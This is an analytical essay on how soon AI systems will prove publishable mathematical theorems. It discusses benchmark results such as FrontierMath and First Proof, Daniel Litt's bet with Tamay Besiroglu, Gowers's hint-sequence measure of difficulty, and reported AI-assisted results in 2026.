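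Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database of Erdős's problems, explains in Alon and colleagues how such a solution can go unnoticed for eighty years. Erdős had conjectured that the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. To find the counterexample, a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem and try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed. They also had to think it worthwhile to extend Erdős's own construction to other number systems, and know enough of a specialised part of number theory to see that existing results would complete the proof.

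Suppose, for illustration, that these four conditions are independent and that one able mathematician in ten meets each of them. Then only one in 10,000 meets all four. A language model already has the specialised knowledge, and it will work on a problem that a mathematician might not think worth the time.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor, believes that the right group of experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent reading and thinking about the AI's proof. Before they saw that proof, though, nobody had a particular reason to bring such a group together. Her point makes the AI's achievement look less superhuman, but it supports the premise, because it means the obstacle was matching the problem with people who could solve it.

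It is unclear how many problems are like this. Litt says that in his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, clever arguments rarely settle well-known problems without new theory, and that AI had not yet had much effect there. If the easy matches are rare, AI could use them up quickly, and the remaining results would come much later. Litt doesn't expect this. He suspects that quite a few other famous problems will turn out to have short solutions, and he doubts that his own area will stay unaffected for long.

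### Almost free attempts

A mathematician can work on only a few questions at a time, and a bad choice can waste months. Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has instead come from people running a system through entire lists of problems to see which ones it solves. An attempt can be quick. According to the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* (2026), a 23-year-old using ChatGPT took just over 80 minutes to solve an Erdős problem that had been open for 60 years.

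If attempts are this cheap, AI systems will probably solve neglected problems first. Famous problems can also have neglected approaches. Specialists knew the unit distance problem very well, but Bloom thinks most of them were trying to prove Erdős's conjecture. Arul Shankar read the model's written reasoning and found that it had spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample.

Running many attempts also produces many failures. Wood warns that the public doesn't see every time AI claimed to have a proof and was wrong. If one proof in a hundred is correct, and a specialist needs a day to judge each one, every correct result takes a hundred days of a specialist's time, however little the computing costs. This is a serious objection to mass-producing proofs in prose, but it has less force for proofs in Lean, because people mainly need to check that the statement is the intended one. Much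 of the case for a short delay therefore depends on checking proofs with little human effort. Otherwise, neither running many attempts nor working through lists of problems would help much.

### Gowers's hint sequences

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how far a problem is from what an expert can already do. In his contribution to Alon and colleagues, he asks how many hints an expert would need in order to reconstruct the proof. He imagines a book of standard hints, each with a code of 0s and 1s, in which the most frequently useful hints have the shortest codes. If the hints for a proof take up $k$ bits in total, an expert could do without them by trying all $2^k$ possibilities. Gowers therefore takes the difficulty to be something like

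$$2^k+t$$

where $t$ is the time the expert needs to complete the proof with the hints in hand. Longer hints reduce $t$ but increase $2^k$. The formula is rough, and Gowers says that it leaves out the time an expert would spend exploring the possible sequences of hints.

Suppose there are 10 plausible moves at each step. A proof that needs 3 correct moves is one of 1,000 sequences, and a proof that needs 8 is one of 100 million. A hint that identified the right sequence would need about 10 bits in the first case and 27 in the second. If it costs a cent to try a sequence, the first search costs at most \$10 and the second at most \$1 million. Even if computing became twice as cheap every year, it would take almost 17 years for the maximum cost of the longer search to fall to \$10.

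Brute force would thus solve problems that need 8 moves long after problems that need 3. A short delay requires better guesses, or a way to recognise a good move before the proof is complete. The table shows how much difference these make.

| Situation | Most attempts needed for 3 steps | Most attempts needed for 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 plausible moves, no sign of progress until the end | 1,000 | 100,000,000 |
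| 3 plausible moves, no sign of progress until the end | 27 | 6,561 |
| 10 plausible moves, each correct move recognisable at once | 30 | 80 |

Training on checked proofs is one way to improve the guesses, but recognising progress can be harder. Will Sawin explains that the most natural way to extend Erdős's construction is to pick one larger number system and stay with it. Any such system gives essentially Erdős's old bound. Somebody who tried this would have seen no sign that the choice of system mattered, and so would have had no reason to try the infinite sequence of ever larger systems that the solution required.

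Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. This takes one bit to write down, but he would count it as more because so few people expected a counterexample to exist. For someone who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the hint would carry $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. The later hints lead the expert to generalise Erdős's construction and then use number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes involved small. Gowers thinks the whole sequence is fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated earlier proof about how few different distances a set of points can have would have needed quite a lot more hints, though he admits he is "speculating wildly".

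On this account, AI might be good at proofs that need few hints but unable to find those that need many. Gowers still bets that progress will not plateau soon. He thinks people could keep their lead on longer sequences of hints only if AI explored the possible hints much less efficiently than they do. He saw no obvious sign of this in the model's written reasoning, although he allows that each step might hide a lot of work. He expects that AI will soon solve many problems that people will struggle to dismiss as easier than they had looked. His bet depends on computing becoming more efficient, so that a small model can do next year what only a large one can do now.

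A proof may seem to need fewer hints once one has seen it. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, warns against calling a finished proof obvious. He lists several choices that anyone attempting this one would have had to get right, such as the size of the primes. But if Gowers did underestimate the number of hints, the model had already managed a harder search than he thought, which makes a plateau at short sequences of hints less likely.

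Gowers made this argument in May 2026, when the unit distance result was the only AI solution of its calibre. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and OpenAI's larger claims came later, so they test his bet.

### Tsimerman and Besiroglu

Tsimerman has made the boldest prediction. In July 2026 he won a Fields Medal and announced he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. He told Understanding AI that "very shortly" AI would be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians currently do. In Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal profile, he expects AI to be clearly better than people at solving mathematical problems within a few years. In his medal lecture he extended the prediction to making conjectures and insightful definitions, as Freiberger and Thomas (2026) report in *ICM 2026*.

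Sina Finance's *菲尔兹奖获得者提出 两年之内AI全面超越人类数学家* (2026) attributes a two-year deadline to him. The attribution is second-hand, and in the other accounts he says only "a few years" or "very shortly", so the exact number deserves little weight. In the same item, Maxim Kontsevich, an earlier Fields medallist, responds that nobody can say.

Tsimerman was sceptical of AI for a long time. Znews' *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân* (2026) dates his change of mind to 2022, when he tried ChatGPT and reasoned that a system able to write poems should also be able to write equations. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports that he later watched AI solve problems he might have worked on himself. For the unit distance problem, he had thought of using number systems of increasing size but found the idea frightening, because such constructions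 take a lot of time and often fail. He also thinks AI may have an edge because it can "play for longer" without getting overwhelmed, though not yet reliably.

Several mathematicians told Understanding AI that AI would not be good at building theories. Tsimerman replied that people had once said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never get from contests to research. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will never do, but a weaker reason to expect success at the next stage, since sceptics who were wrong before could still be right about theory-building. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, agrees that mathematicians pay too much attention to current abilities and too little to the trend, but he thinks the evidence so far fits both a ceiling and continued progress.

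Tsimerman's new job gives him some stake in AI's success. Woit (2026) remarks in *Requiem for a Field?* that OpenAI pays far more than universities do. But Tsimerman set out his views before he announced the move, and Globes reports that he had already stopped supervising graduate students who weren't working on AI.

Klainerman, who studies the mathematics of black holes, calls the predictions irresponsible because they demoralise young mathematicians. His main objection is that Tsimerman treats mathematics as a closed system. He argues that it looks closed only to someone who thinks its purpose is to settle famous problems in established fields. In those fields the questions and concepts already exist, and AI can search the literature and combine known methods. Inventing a concept is different, and Klainerman asks what loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) could have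 led to the discovery of calculus.

His question points to a limit of the training loop, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a new definition is good. Klainerman's own example is the equation of degree five. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions, and his explanation, rather than Abel's proof, transformed algebra.

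This is a strong reply to the prediction that AI will soon be better than people at all of mathematics, but a much weaker argument against a short delay for publishable theorems. Most papers don't introduce a concept as important as Galois's, and Klainerman accepts that well-formulated problems in established fields suit AI. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, expects people to supply new theories while AI handles the technical details, and he expects more of the work to count as technical details over time. Someone could agree with Deng and still think that AI will prove publishable theorems within months of mastering a benchmark.

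Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, made a narrower prediction when he took the optimistic side of the bet with Litt about *Annals*-quality papers. Litt gave AI only a 25% chance of success, so the bet made sense for Besiroglu if he thought the chance was higher. He could have put it at 40% and expected any success to come near the deadline, so the bet alone doesn't show that he expected a delay of only months.

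### Whether laboratories will lose interest

Several mathematicians have told Williamson that they expect the big AI laboratories to "give up on mathematics soon". He calls this "wishful thinking". He argues that nobody understands well enough why the models work to say where they will stop improving, so the best guide is how their performance has changed. He relies mainly on METR's measurements, which suggest that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a person, is growing exponentially. Williamson thinks this measure is relevant to mathematics because researchers can spend decades on one problem.

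This is evidence that AI systems will improve, but it doesn't show that companies will keep spending money on mathematics. Progress in mathematics may not depend on that spending. The 23-year-old who solved an Erdős problem in 80 minutes used ChatGPT, a general product that anyone can use. If the companies turned to other subjects and their general models kept improving, mathematicians could still try those models on their own problems, though very expensive attempts that require thousands of agents would become rarer.

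Exponential growth does not guarantee a short delay either. A working year has about 250 days, so the length of task that AI can complete has to double about eight times to get from a day to a year. If each doubling takes four months, that is almost three years. Anyone who expects a delay of months has to believe that many problems have stayed open for years because hardly anyone tried the right approach, and that their proofs are much shorter than those years suggest.

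## The case for a long delay

A question can be hard for people and easy for a model for reasons that have little to do with research. If so, high test scores are weak evidence of when new theorems will follow. Daniel Litt, a number theorist and algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto, has made this argument in the most detail. He also bet on it, and conceded in August 2026, more than three years before the bet was due. His arguments are about what AI systems can prove, so they bear on the research lag.

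### Knowledge in place of reasoning

Someone attempting a hard problem usually lacks an intermediate result that the solution needs. They have to notice that it would help, and then prove it or find it. In an interview that Epoch AI published in January 2026, Litt argued that much of the reasoning happens at this point. A model that has memorised the literature already has the result, so it can answer without the reasoning that made the question a good test. At that time, the best models were not very successful researchers, even though a person with their scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard questions with known answers, probably would be.

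The theorem about coins of 3 and 5 units is a small example. Once somebody suggests checking 8, 9 and 10, the proof takes one line. Thinking to look for three payable amounts in a row is harder, but a model trained on a textbook that contains the trick can skip that step.

FrontierMath questions have ratings for background knowledge, execution (how long and fiddly the work is) and creativity. Greg Burnham, one of the interviewers, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on questions that needed more background or execution, but its scores did not correlate with the creativity rating. He saw the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5 and other models.

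The missing correlation fits Litt's argument, but the effect of background knowledge fits it less well, because a model with complete knowledge of the literature should not have done poorly on obscure topics. The creativity ratings may also have measured very little. Litt pointed out that busy people tend to write questions they already know how to solve, so few of the questions can have required a new idea.

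But knowledge also helps in research. A model that already knows a lemma doesn't have to rediscover it, and the solution to the unit distance problem relied heavily on existing number theory. Litt came to accept this, saying in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, an August 2026 interview, that models still lacked many human skills but were so superhuman in other areas that they could make up for it.

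This leaves the problems whose key lemma nobody has ever stated. In January Litt said that perhaps none of the ideas a model had given him for a deep open problem had passed "the sniff test". The best evidence against him came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude, the company's AI model.

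The newsletter thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and Claude then came up with dozens of steps that amazed him. For one step, which concerned a weighted count of the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested using a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. If the account is accurate, Claude was finding intermediate steps that it could not have looked up. Alpöge's employer sells Claude, so he is not a neutral witness, but he does say the starting ideas were his own.

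### Problems that take months

In January Litt thought that the biggest obstacle to automating good mathematics, as with any other job, was that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months. He added that he would not be surprised if they began to do high-quality research once they could write software on that scale.

Litt's own work shows why he thinks time matters. He heard about a problem in a talk in 2016, made no progress on it, and solved it in 2024 using a theorem that others had proved only the year before. He also thinks mathematicians need time to "make friends" with a new object by playing with examples and special cases until they develop an intuition for it. A model could read Peter Scholze's work on a new kind of space, but Litt doubted that it could get used to these spaces unless developers trained a new model, which would cost far more than asking a person to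 learn about them.

Burnham noticed a tension between this and Litt's other claim, that models lacked good ideas, since more time might not help a system that never has one. Litt agreed. He suggested that a new technique may just be a hundred old things put together, in which case finding one would require time, but he didn't know whether it would also require something else.

How many years a problem takes to solve is a poor guide to how much work it needs. For most of the eight years between 2016 and 2024, Litt was working on other things and the theorem he needed did not exist. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems and said that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade, but perhaps hardly anybody had tried some of them. Willison (2026) reports that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem.

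The Riemann hypothesis is a better test because generations of mathematicians did try to prove it. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced a result that Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* calls an important stepping stone. It ends 41 days later with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. The formal proof has about 17 million lines. A person directed the work, so this does not show that a model can run a long project by itself. But the argument from long tasks is much weaker if a well-directed model can do in six weeks what mathematicians had failed to do since 1859.

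### Wrong proofs

Litt told The World, in *AI is rapidly changing math, and mathematicians are defining their role* (2026), that AI models are "not truth-seeking", and he had seen the results in arXiv papers on the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. Cranks used to leave the conjecture alone because it was too technical for them to write anything comprehensible about it. In September and October 2025, Litt counted 12 or 13 new papers that mentioned it in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense, and the style made it clear to him that language models had written them. One had such a sensible introduction that he had to read to the middle to find the nonsense.

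People who use the models can be overconfident too. In February 2026 one team thought six of its ten answers to the First Proof problems were probably correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six.

This reason to expect a long delay is much weaker for proofs in Lean. OpenAI published Lean versions of its ten results. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also in Lean, and the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified it the day after its release, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

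In January Litt expected the problem to persist in areas where formalization was impractical. By August he was less worried about part of this. In *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), a talk in which he imagines a possible course for the coming years, formalization requires few resources by 2028. He also sees no reason why models couldn't check that a formal statement is the intended one.

### Strong on inequalities, weak in algebraic geometry

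In January Litt said that models were definitely better than him at proving inequalities. They were much worse at algebraic geometry, the study of shapes given by polynomial equations. When asked to prove something in that field, a model would search the literature for the statement or something very close to it, and perhaps add one or two steps of reasoning. It made a more serious attempt in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

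He offered two explanations. There is probably more training data on inequalities, and developers can easily generate more. Models can also write code, which is a natural way to search for a counterexample to an inequality, but many questions in algebraic geometry concern objects so abstract that no obvious program would help.

In December 2025 The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* already reported an exception, in which GPT-5 solved an open problem for the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry than usual. Nobody had yet peer-reviewed the result.

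The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 fits Litt's second explanation quite well, although it looks like a much bigger exception because the conjecture belongs partly to algebraic geometry and dates to 1939 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). The conjecture claims that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is constant, then other polynomials can reverse the map. To refute it, one needs a map for which that determinant is constant and two points that the map sends to the same place, and a computer can check both. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

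Litt's explanation fits another result from Alpöge and Claude less well. In August Alpöge announced that the six-sphere, the six-dimensional version of the surface of a ball, has a complex structure, which roughly means that one can do calculus with complex numbers on it. Quanta Magazine reports that the announcement came with a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude. The result is in abstract geometry, and no short computation can confirm it.

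Litt also suggested thinking of a model as one mathematician, with some strengths and weaknesses. There were only three or four good models in January, and they tended to solve the same problems, while every problem in the benchmarks had been solved by at least one person. If this is right, a million copies of a model are worth much less than a million mathematicians, because the copies will all get stuck on the same problems.

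This version of the argument has held up better. In his August talk, Litt described three groups that found very similar proofs of a conjecture by Uriel Feige at almost the same time. Two of the groups disclosed that AI had found their proofs. OpenAI reproduced Anthropic's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Anthropic reproduced many of OpenAI's results. Some of this overlap is expected, because a problem is easier to solve once you know that another model has solved it. But that doesn't explain the similar proofs of Feige's conjecture if the groups were working independently.

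### The bet with Besiroglu

On 9 March 2025, Litt posted a thread making fun of exaggerated claims about AI. In the discussion that followed, he said that models would probably be doing high-quality mathematical research within the next couple of decades. Tamay Besiroglu thought it would happen sooner and proposed a bet.

Besiroglu set out the terms on Manifold. He wins if the best AI models of March 2030 can write number theory papers as good as those that *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025. The models must do new research without detailed mathematical guidance, and may use up to $100,000 of computation per paper. Litt is the judge, and he chose the budget as a rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper.

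If AI succeeds, Litt pays $750. If it fails, Besiroglu pays $250. Suppose that the probability of success is $q$. Litt's average gain in dollars is then

$$250(1-q)-750q=250-1000q$$

This is zero when $q$ is 25%. Litt expects to make money if $q is lower, and Besiroglu does if it is higher. Accepting these odds shows only that Litt put the chance at 25% or less. In January 2026 he said 25% was still about right, though he would go a little higher.

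Litt and Besiroglu later agreed that a single success would not normally be enough, because the bet was about what models can do repeatedly. They made an exception for something as big as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Litt, who was judging his own bet, also said he would lean towards Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear.

Litt has described the bet in different ways. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes a February 2026 statement in which the standard is "the best few papers published in 2025", produced at a cost comparable to that of human experts. A trader on the Manifold page estimates that *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so "the best few" is a much higher standard than the level of *Annals*. But the statement doesn't mention number theory, and success would be easier if a system could work in any field. In August Litt went back to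 number theory papers at the level of *Annals*.

By January, Litt also thought the bet was a very poor proxy for what he had meant it to measure, which was whether AI would be better than top mathematicians at research in general. Some people write an *Annals* paper every year and Litt had written one in his career, but he could still prove things that they couldn't. An AI that met the bet's terms might likewise leave plenty of research for people to do.

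The Manifold market on the bet hardly moved. Traders gave AI a 63% chance on 28 October 2025 and 56% by 17 December, according to two copies of Besiroglu's page, and 63% again on 19 April 2026. By then Litt, who is judging the bet, had said publicly that he expected to lose it, so it's odd that traders still gave him a 37% chance of winning. They were paying attention, as the total amount traded had nearly doubled since December. Some doubted that a model could succeed repeatedly, and another feared that a company might claim success while hiding a lot of human guidance. The price may therefore have reflected doubts about how Litt would settle the bet as well as about AI.

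### Why Litt changed his mind

First Proof was a good test of Litt's argument about knowledge, because no model could have memorised its unpublished proofs. Litt had weakly expected AI systems to solve two or three of the ten problems in the first batch, but they appeared to have solved six to eight. In his statement that February he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet."

He did not think AI was doing the best kind of research yet. In March he told The World that, as a rule of thumb, AI could do what a world expert in an area would find easy. He thought AI would probably be able to do high-quality research on its own, though he expected people working with AI to do even better.

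Litt conceded in early August, within days of OpenAI's announcement about the ten problems. He told Be Giant that "it still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon. If he had a chance $p$ of winning, waiting was worth $-750+1000p$ dollars on average, so by conceding he gave up only $10 for each percentage point of $p$. His concession shows that he thought $p$ was small, but not that any system had met the terms.

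OpenAI's results may not have met the bet's terms even on cost. A cost of $2,000 per solution seems far below the bet's $100,000 limit, but Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If only one attempt in fifty worked, each solution really cost $100,000. The written terms don't specify whether failed attempts count towards the budget.

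Litt says he was wrong about both the date and the missing capabilities, which were easier to add than he expected and in some cases unnecessary. He had also imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper would be able to write any other. In August he thought this was "definitely not true", because the best AI work still covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. His revised view therefore allows for a long delay in some areas of mathematics.

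By September, Litt was working from the premise that AI will soon be "robustly superhuman" at most or all aspects of mathematics (*A beginning for mathematics*, 2026). He writes that existing systems can already produce fairly high-quality results for a few dollars.

In January, Litt had put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at about 15%. Spread evenly, that is only 1.6% for the first year, and the proof came in the first year. He also lost a second bet, made at even odds in December 2024 with Matt Schwartz, who thought that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. Litt was not alone in expecting a longer wait. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

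Litt had also predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium Prize Problem autonomously within ten years. The Riemann proof doesn't refute this or meet the exception in the bet with Besiroglu, because Alpöge supplied some of the ideas. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September may refute the forecast. Understanding AI counts that work as a solution of the Millennium problem, so if OpenAI's agents had no mathematical help, Litt was wrong within a year.

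### Theories and questions

In January Litt listed what would convince him that AI was doing deeper research: an interesting new definition, a good question or conjecture, the development of a theory, or a technique with no real precursor in the literature. He didn't think he had seen any of these. In September he wrote that AI was "arguably" still worse than people at building theories and asking questions. He now thinks it would be unwise for mathematicians to rely on this advantage, because AI is improving much faster than universities can adapt.

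These skills might take longer because Lean cannot test whether a concept is good, and people may need a very long time to find out. Patel gives an example from astronomy in his introduction to the interview *Terence Tao*. Copernicus was right to put the sun at the centre, but his model used circular orbits and was less accurate than the older earth-centred one. A training process that rewarded accurate predictions would have rejected the better idea. Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson* discusses conceptual breakthroughs in mathematics whose value took up to a century to become clear.

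David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks that most of the value lies in concepts. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes what he considers his second-best theorem. Its proof takes only a few pages with the right preliminary definitions. He says that the preliminaries are even easier, and the hard part was thinking of them.

Litt suggested testing for new ideas by waiting five years and counting the results that other people have proved with them. His example is the proof of a conjecture about finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements). *Annals* was right to publish it because it introduced a method that became hugely influential. Litt and Aaron Landesman once solved a 40-year-old problem but didn't publish the solution in *Annals*, because it turned out not to be very interesting. The age of a problem is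 therefore weak evidence that its solution is *Annals*-level. Nobody could use Litt's test on the AI proofs of 2026 until 2031, a year after the deadline of his bet.

It is hard to say whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains a new idea of this kind. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize the problem because they are fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. The proof, as Alpöge describes it, sounds more like a connection. He calls the argument a descendant of one by Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, a setting similar to the whole numbers but easier to work with.

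Litt had expected something similar. He said in January that a proof should resemble André Weil's for that easier setting, and that the obstacle was that some of Weil's steps make no sense for whole numbers. Claude and Alpöge apparently found a replacement for the corresponding steps in Stepanov's argument. If other mathematicians can use it elsewhere, it will be hard to deny that AI can help invent techniques. *Understanding AI* reports that the proof is still too long and too rough for anyone to tell whether they can.

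Several people, including Klainerman, still expect AI to fall short here, or did when they last spoke about it. Tao argued in March that AI makes papers richer and broader but not deeper, and that people and AI working together would dominate mathematics for a lot longer. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed in July expected AI to complement them, at least in the near future. Tao's remarks and these interviews predate the Riemann proof, so some of them may have changed their minds.

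A forecast about theory-building needs a definition of success. One possible definition comes from a Manifold question on whether AIs will be widely recognized as having developed a new, innovative, foundational theory before 2030. The theory must be primarily the work of AI, and more than ten mathematicians at American and European universities, including at least two living Fields medallists, must vouch for it. This is a very high standard, and a good theory from 2029 could easily miss the deadline while people were still learning it.

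Publishable theorems don't have to meet anything like this standard. Litt tries to put a new idea into each of his papers but doesn't always manage it, and he says most mathematicians don't have many new ideas.

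## Do benchmark scores predict research results?

Litt argued that a model that has memorised the literature can pass very hard tests and still be a poor researcher. Several groups have since tested the same AI models on questions that resemble research to different degrees, which makes it possible to check his claim. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 97.6% of the hardest questions in FrontierMath, proved seven of the ten results in First Proof's latest batch, and settled 3% of a list of difficult open problems. Benchmark scores give some indication of which system will do best on open problems, but they are a poor guide to how many it will solve.

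These tests concern publishable proofs or answers used as proxies for them. Journal acceptance is relevant here only as one possible end point for the research lag.

### FrontierMath's set questions

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced hundreds of original problems that experts wrote across the major branches of modern mathematics. Each has a known answer that a computer can compare with the model's. A much easier question of this kind might ask how many whole-number amounts are impossible to pay exactly with coins of 3 and 5 units. A model could find the answer, 4, by checking the amounts up to 20, and it would get full marks without proving that every larger amount can be paid.

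FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to early graduate level, and Tier 4 is meant to be research level. In July 2025 the best model scored 6.3% on Tier 4 (Wolf 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. The best score reached 48% in May 2026 and 97.6% that September.

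The last two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI released a corrected set of problems in June. Digital Applied (2026) reports Epoch AI's observation that scores rose across the board on the corrected set while the ranking of the models stayed similar. This would happen if the old answer key had marked some correct answers wrong, so part of the jump from 48% probably came from better marking. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. A score of 97.6% is consistent with 40 correct answers out of the other 41, which leaves almost no room to tell the best systems apart.

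OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and had access to 28 of those 48 problems with their solutions. That access is a reason to be careful with its models' scores, but it can't explain most of the rise. A model that could reproduce all 28 answers but solve no other problems would have scored 58%.

Early scores on FrontierMath misled even the people who ran it. When OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, expected the model to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* later concluded that Glazer and its own author, who had been just as shocked, had read too much into the score. Since the score did not reliably predict performance in a contest for school students, it was unlikely to predict research results well.

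Epoch AI also estimated how far the models of the time could get with unlimited attempts. It ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and pooled the results with runs of other models. The pooled runs solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI guessed in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that the ceiling was below 70%. Models released in 2026 went far beyond that. Repeated attempts can only show what the models tested are able to solve.

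### First Proof's unpublished lemmas

Most research ends in a proof, which a computer cannot compare with a stored answer. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford, declined an invitation to write questions of the kind AI companies use because he wanted a broader, independent public test (The Indian Express, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). He and ten colleagues started First Proof, and in February 2026 they gave the public a week to try the first ten lemmas, each with a proof of at most five pages.

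The results of this first batch are hard to interpret. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, public systems such as GPT-5.2 Pro gave the organisers confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only two held up. OpenAI claimed six probable successes with an unreleased model. It acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts. The Sociable adds that experts worked alongside the model, although the rules did not allow human mathematical input.

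The first batch could therefore support a success rate of 20% or of 60%. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, nobody graded the answers formally, and the organisers found some nearly impossible to check.

For the second batch, in May and June, the organisers ran every test themselves. Each system received ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without help. The organisers also made the test harder than a random sample of lemmas would be. According to *First Proof Second Batch*, the contributors first tried their problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten that the organisers used.

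Two or three referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection. A proof with a gap could still pass with minor revisions, but only if the referee was so confident an expert could fix the gap that nobody would need to review the correction.

ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls AI models many times and checks their work, may have solved all seven of the second-batch problems that received a passing answer. Figures in the organisers' October press release comparing the second and third batches (First Proof, 2026) imply that ProofCouncil solved seven problems in the second batch and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) puts the best system's score at "six or seven".

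The contributors had recorded in advance how hard each problem was, but human effort was a poor predictor of which problems AI could solve. Larry Guth's geometry problem took him about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, and no system made substantial progress on it. A problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation took three mathematicians four or five weeks, yet one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

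Closeness to published work was a better guide. Richard Schwartz had spent about four years, off and on, solving a question about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years, and he set the systems a variant of it. He thought someone who didn't know his solution might work on the variant for years, but a good graduate student who did know it could finish fairly quickly. Three systems solved the variant, all by translating his published proof. Several solutions copied his labels without citing him.

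In the third batch, the organisers scored correctness from −1 to 1 so that a wrong proof would score lower than a blank answer. A solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The table compares the three batches.

| Batch | Longest human proof | Who ran the systems | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
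| First, February 2026 | 5 pages | Participants | 2 of 10 for public systems; OpenAI claimed 6 |
| Second, June 2026 | 8 pages | First Proof | ProofCouncil 7, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro 5 |
| Third, October 2026 | 12 pages | First Proof | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3, Humanize 0 |

With only ten problems in a batch, an improvement of two could easily come from the choice of problems. The cost of OpenAI's entry fell more strikingly, from \$117 in the second batch to \$36 in the third, or from about \$23 to about \$5 per correct proof. ProofCouncil's nine correct proofs cost about \$210 each.

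General AI benchmarks would have made Humanize, the system that solved nothing, look much closer to the leaders in mathematics than it was. Humanize uses Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones on general benchmarks. First Proof's referees found Humanize generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025, which was ten months old by then.

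### Open problems with checkable answers

First Proof's problems are new to the AI systems, but someone has already solved each of them in a few pages. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems instead consists of problems that nobody had solved when they were added. To make grading possible, Epoch AI chose problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check.

One of them requires finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Finding one is very hard, but a computer can check a proposed matrix in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

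This design excludes most of mathematics, because most open problems call for a proof of a general statement. It also means that some of the problems may have no solution of the required kind. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% have none, so even a perfect system might not solve more than 60%.

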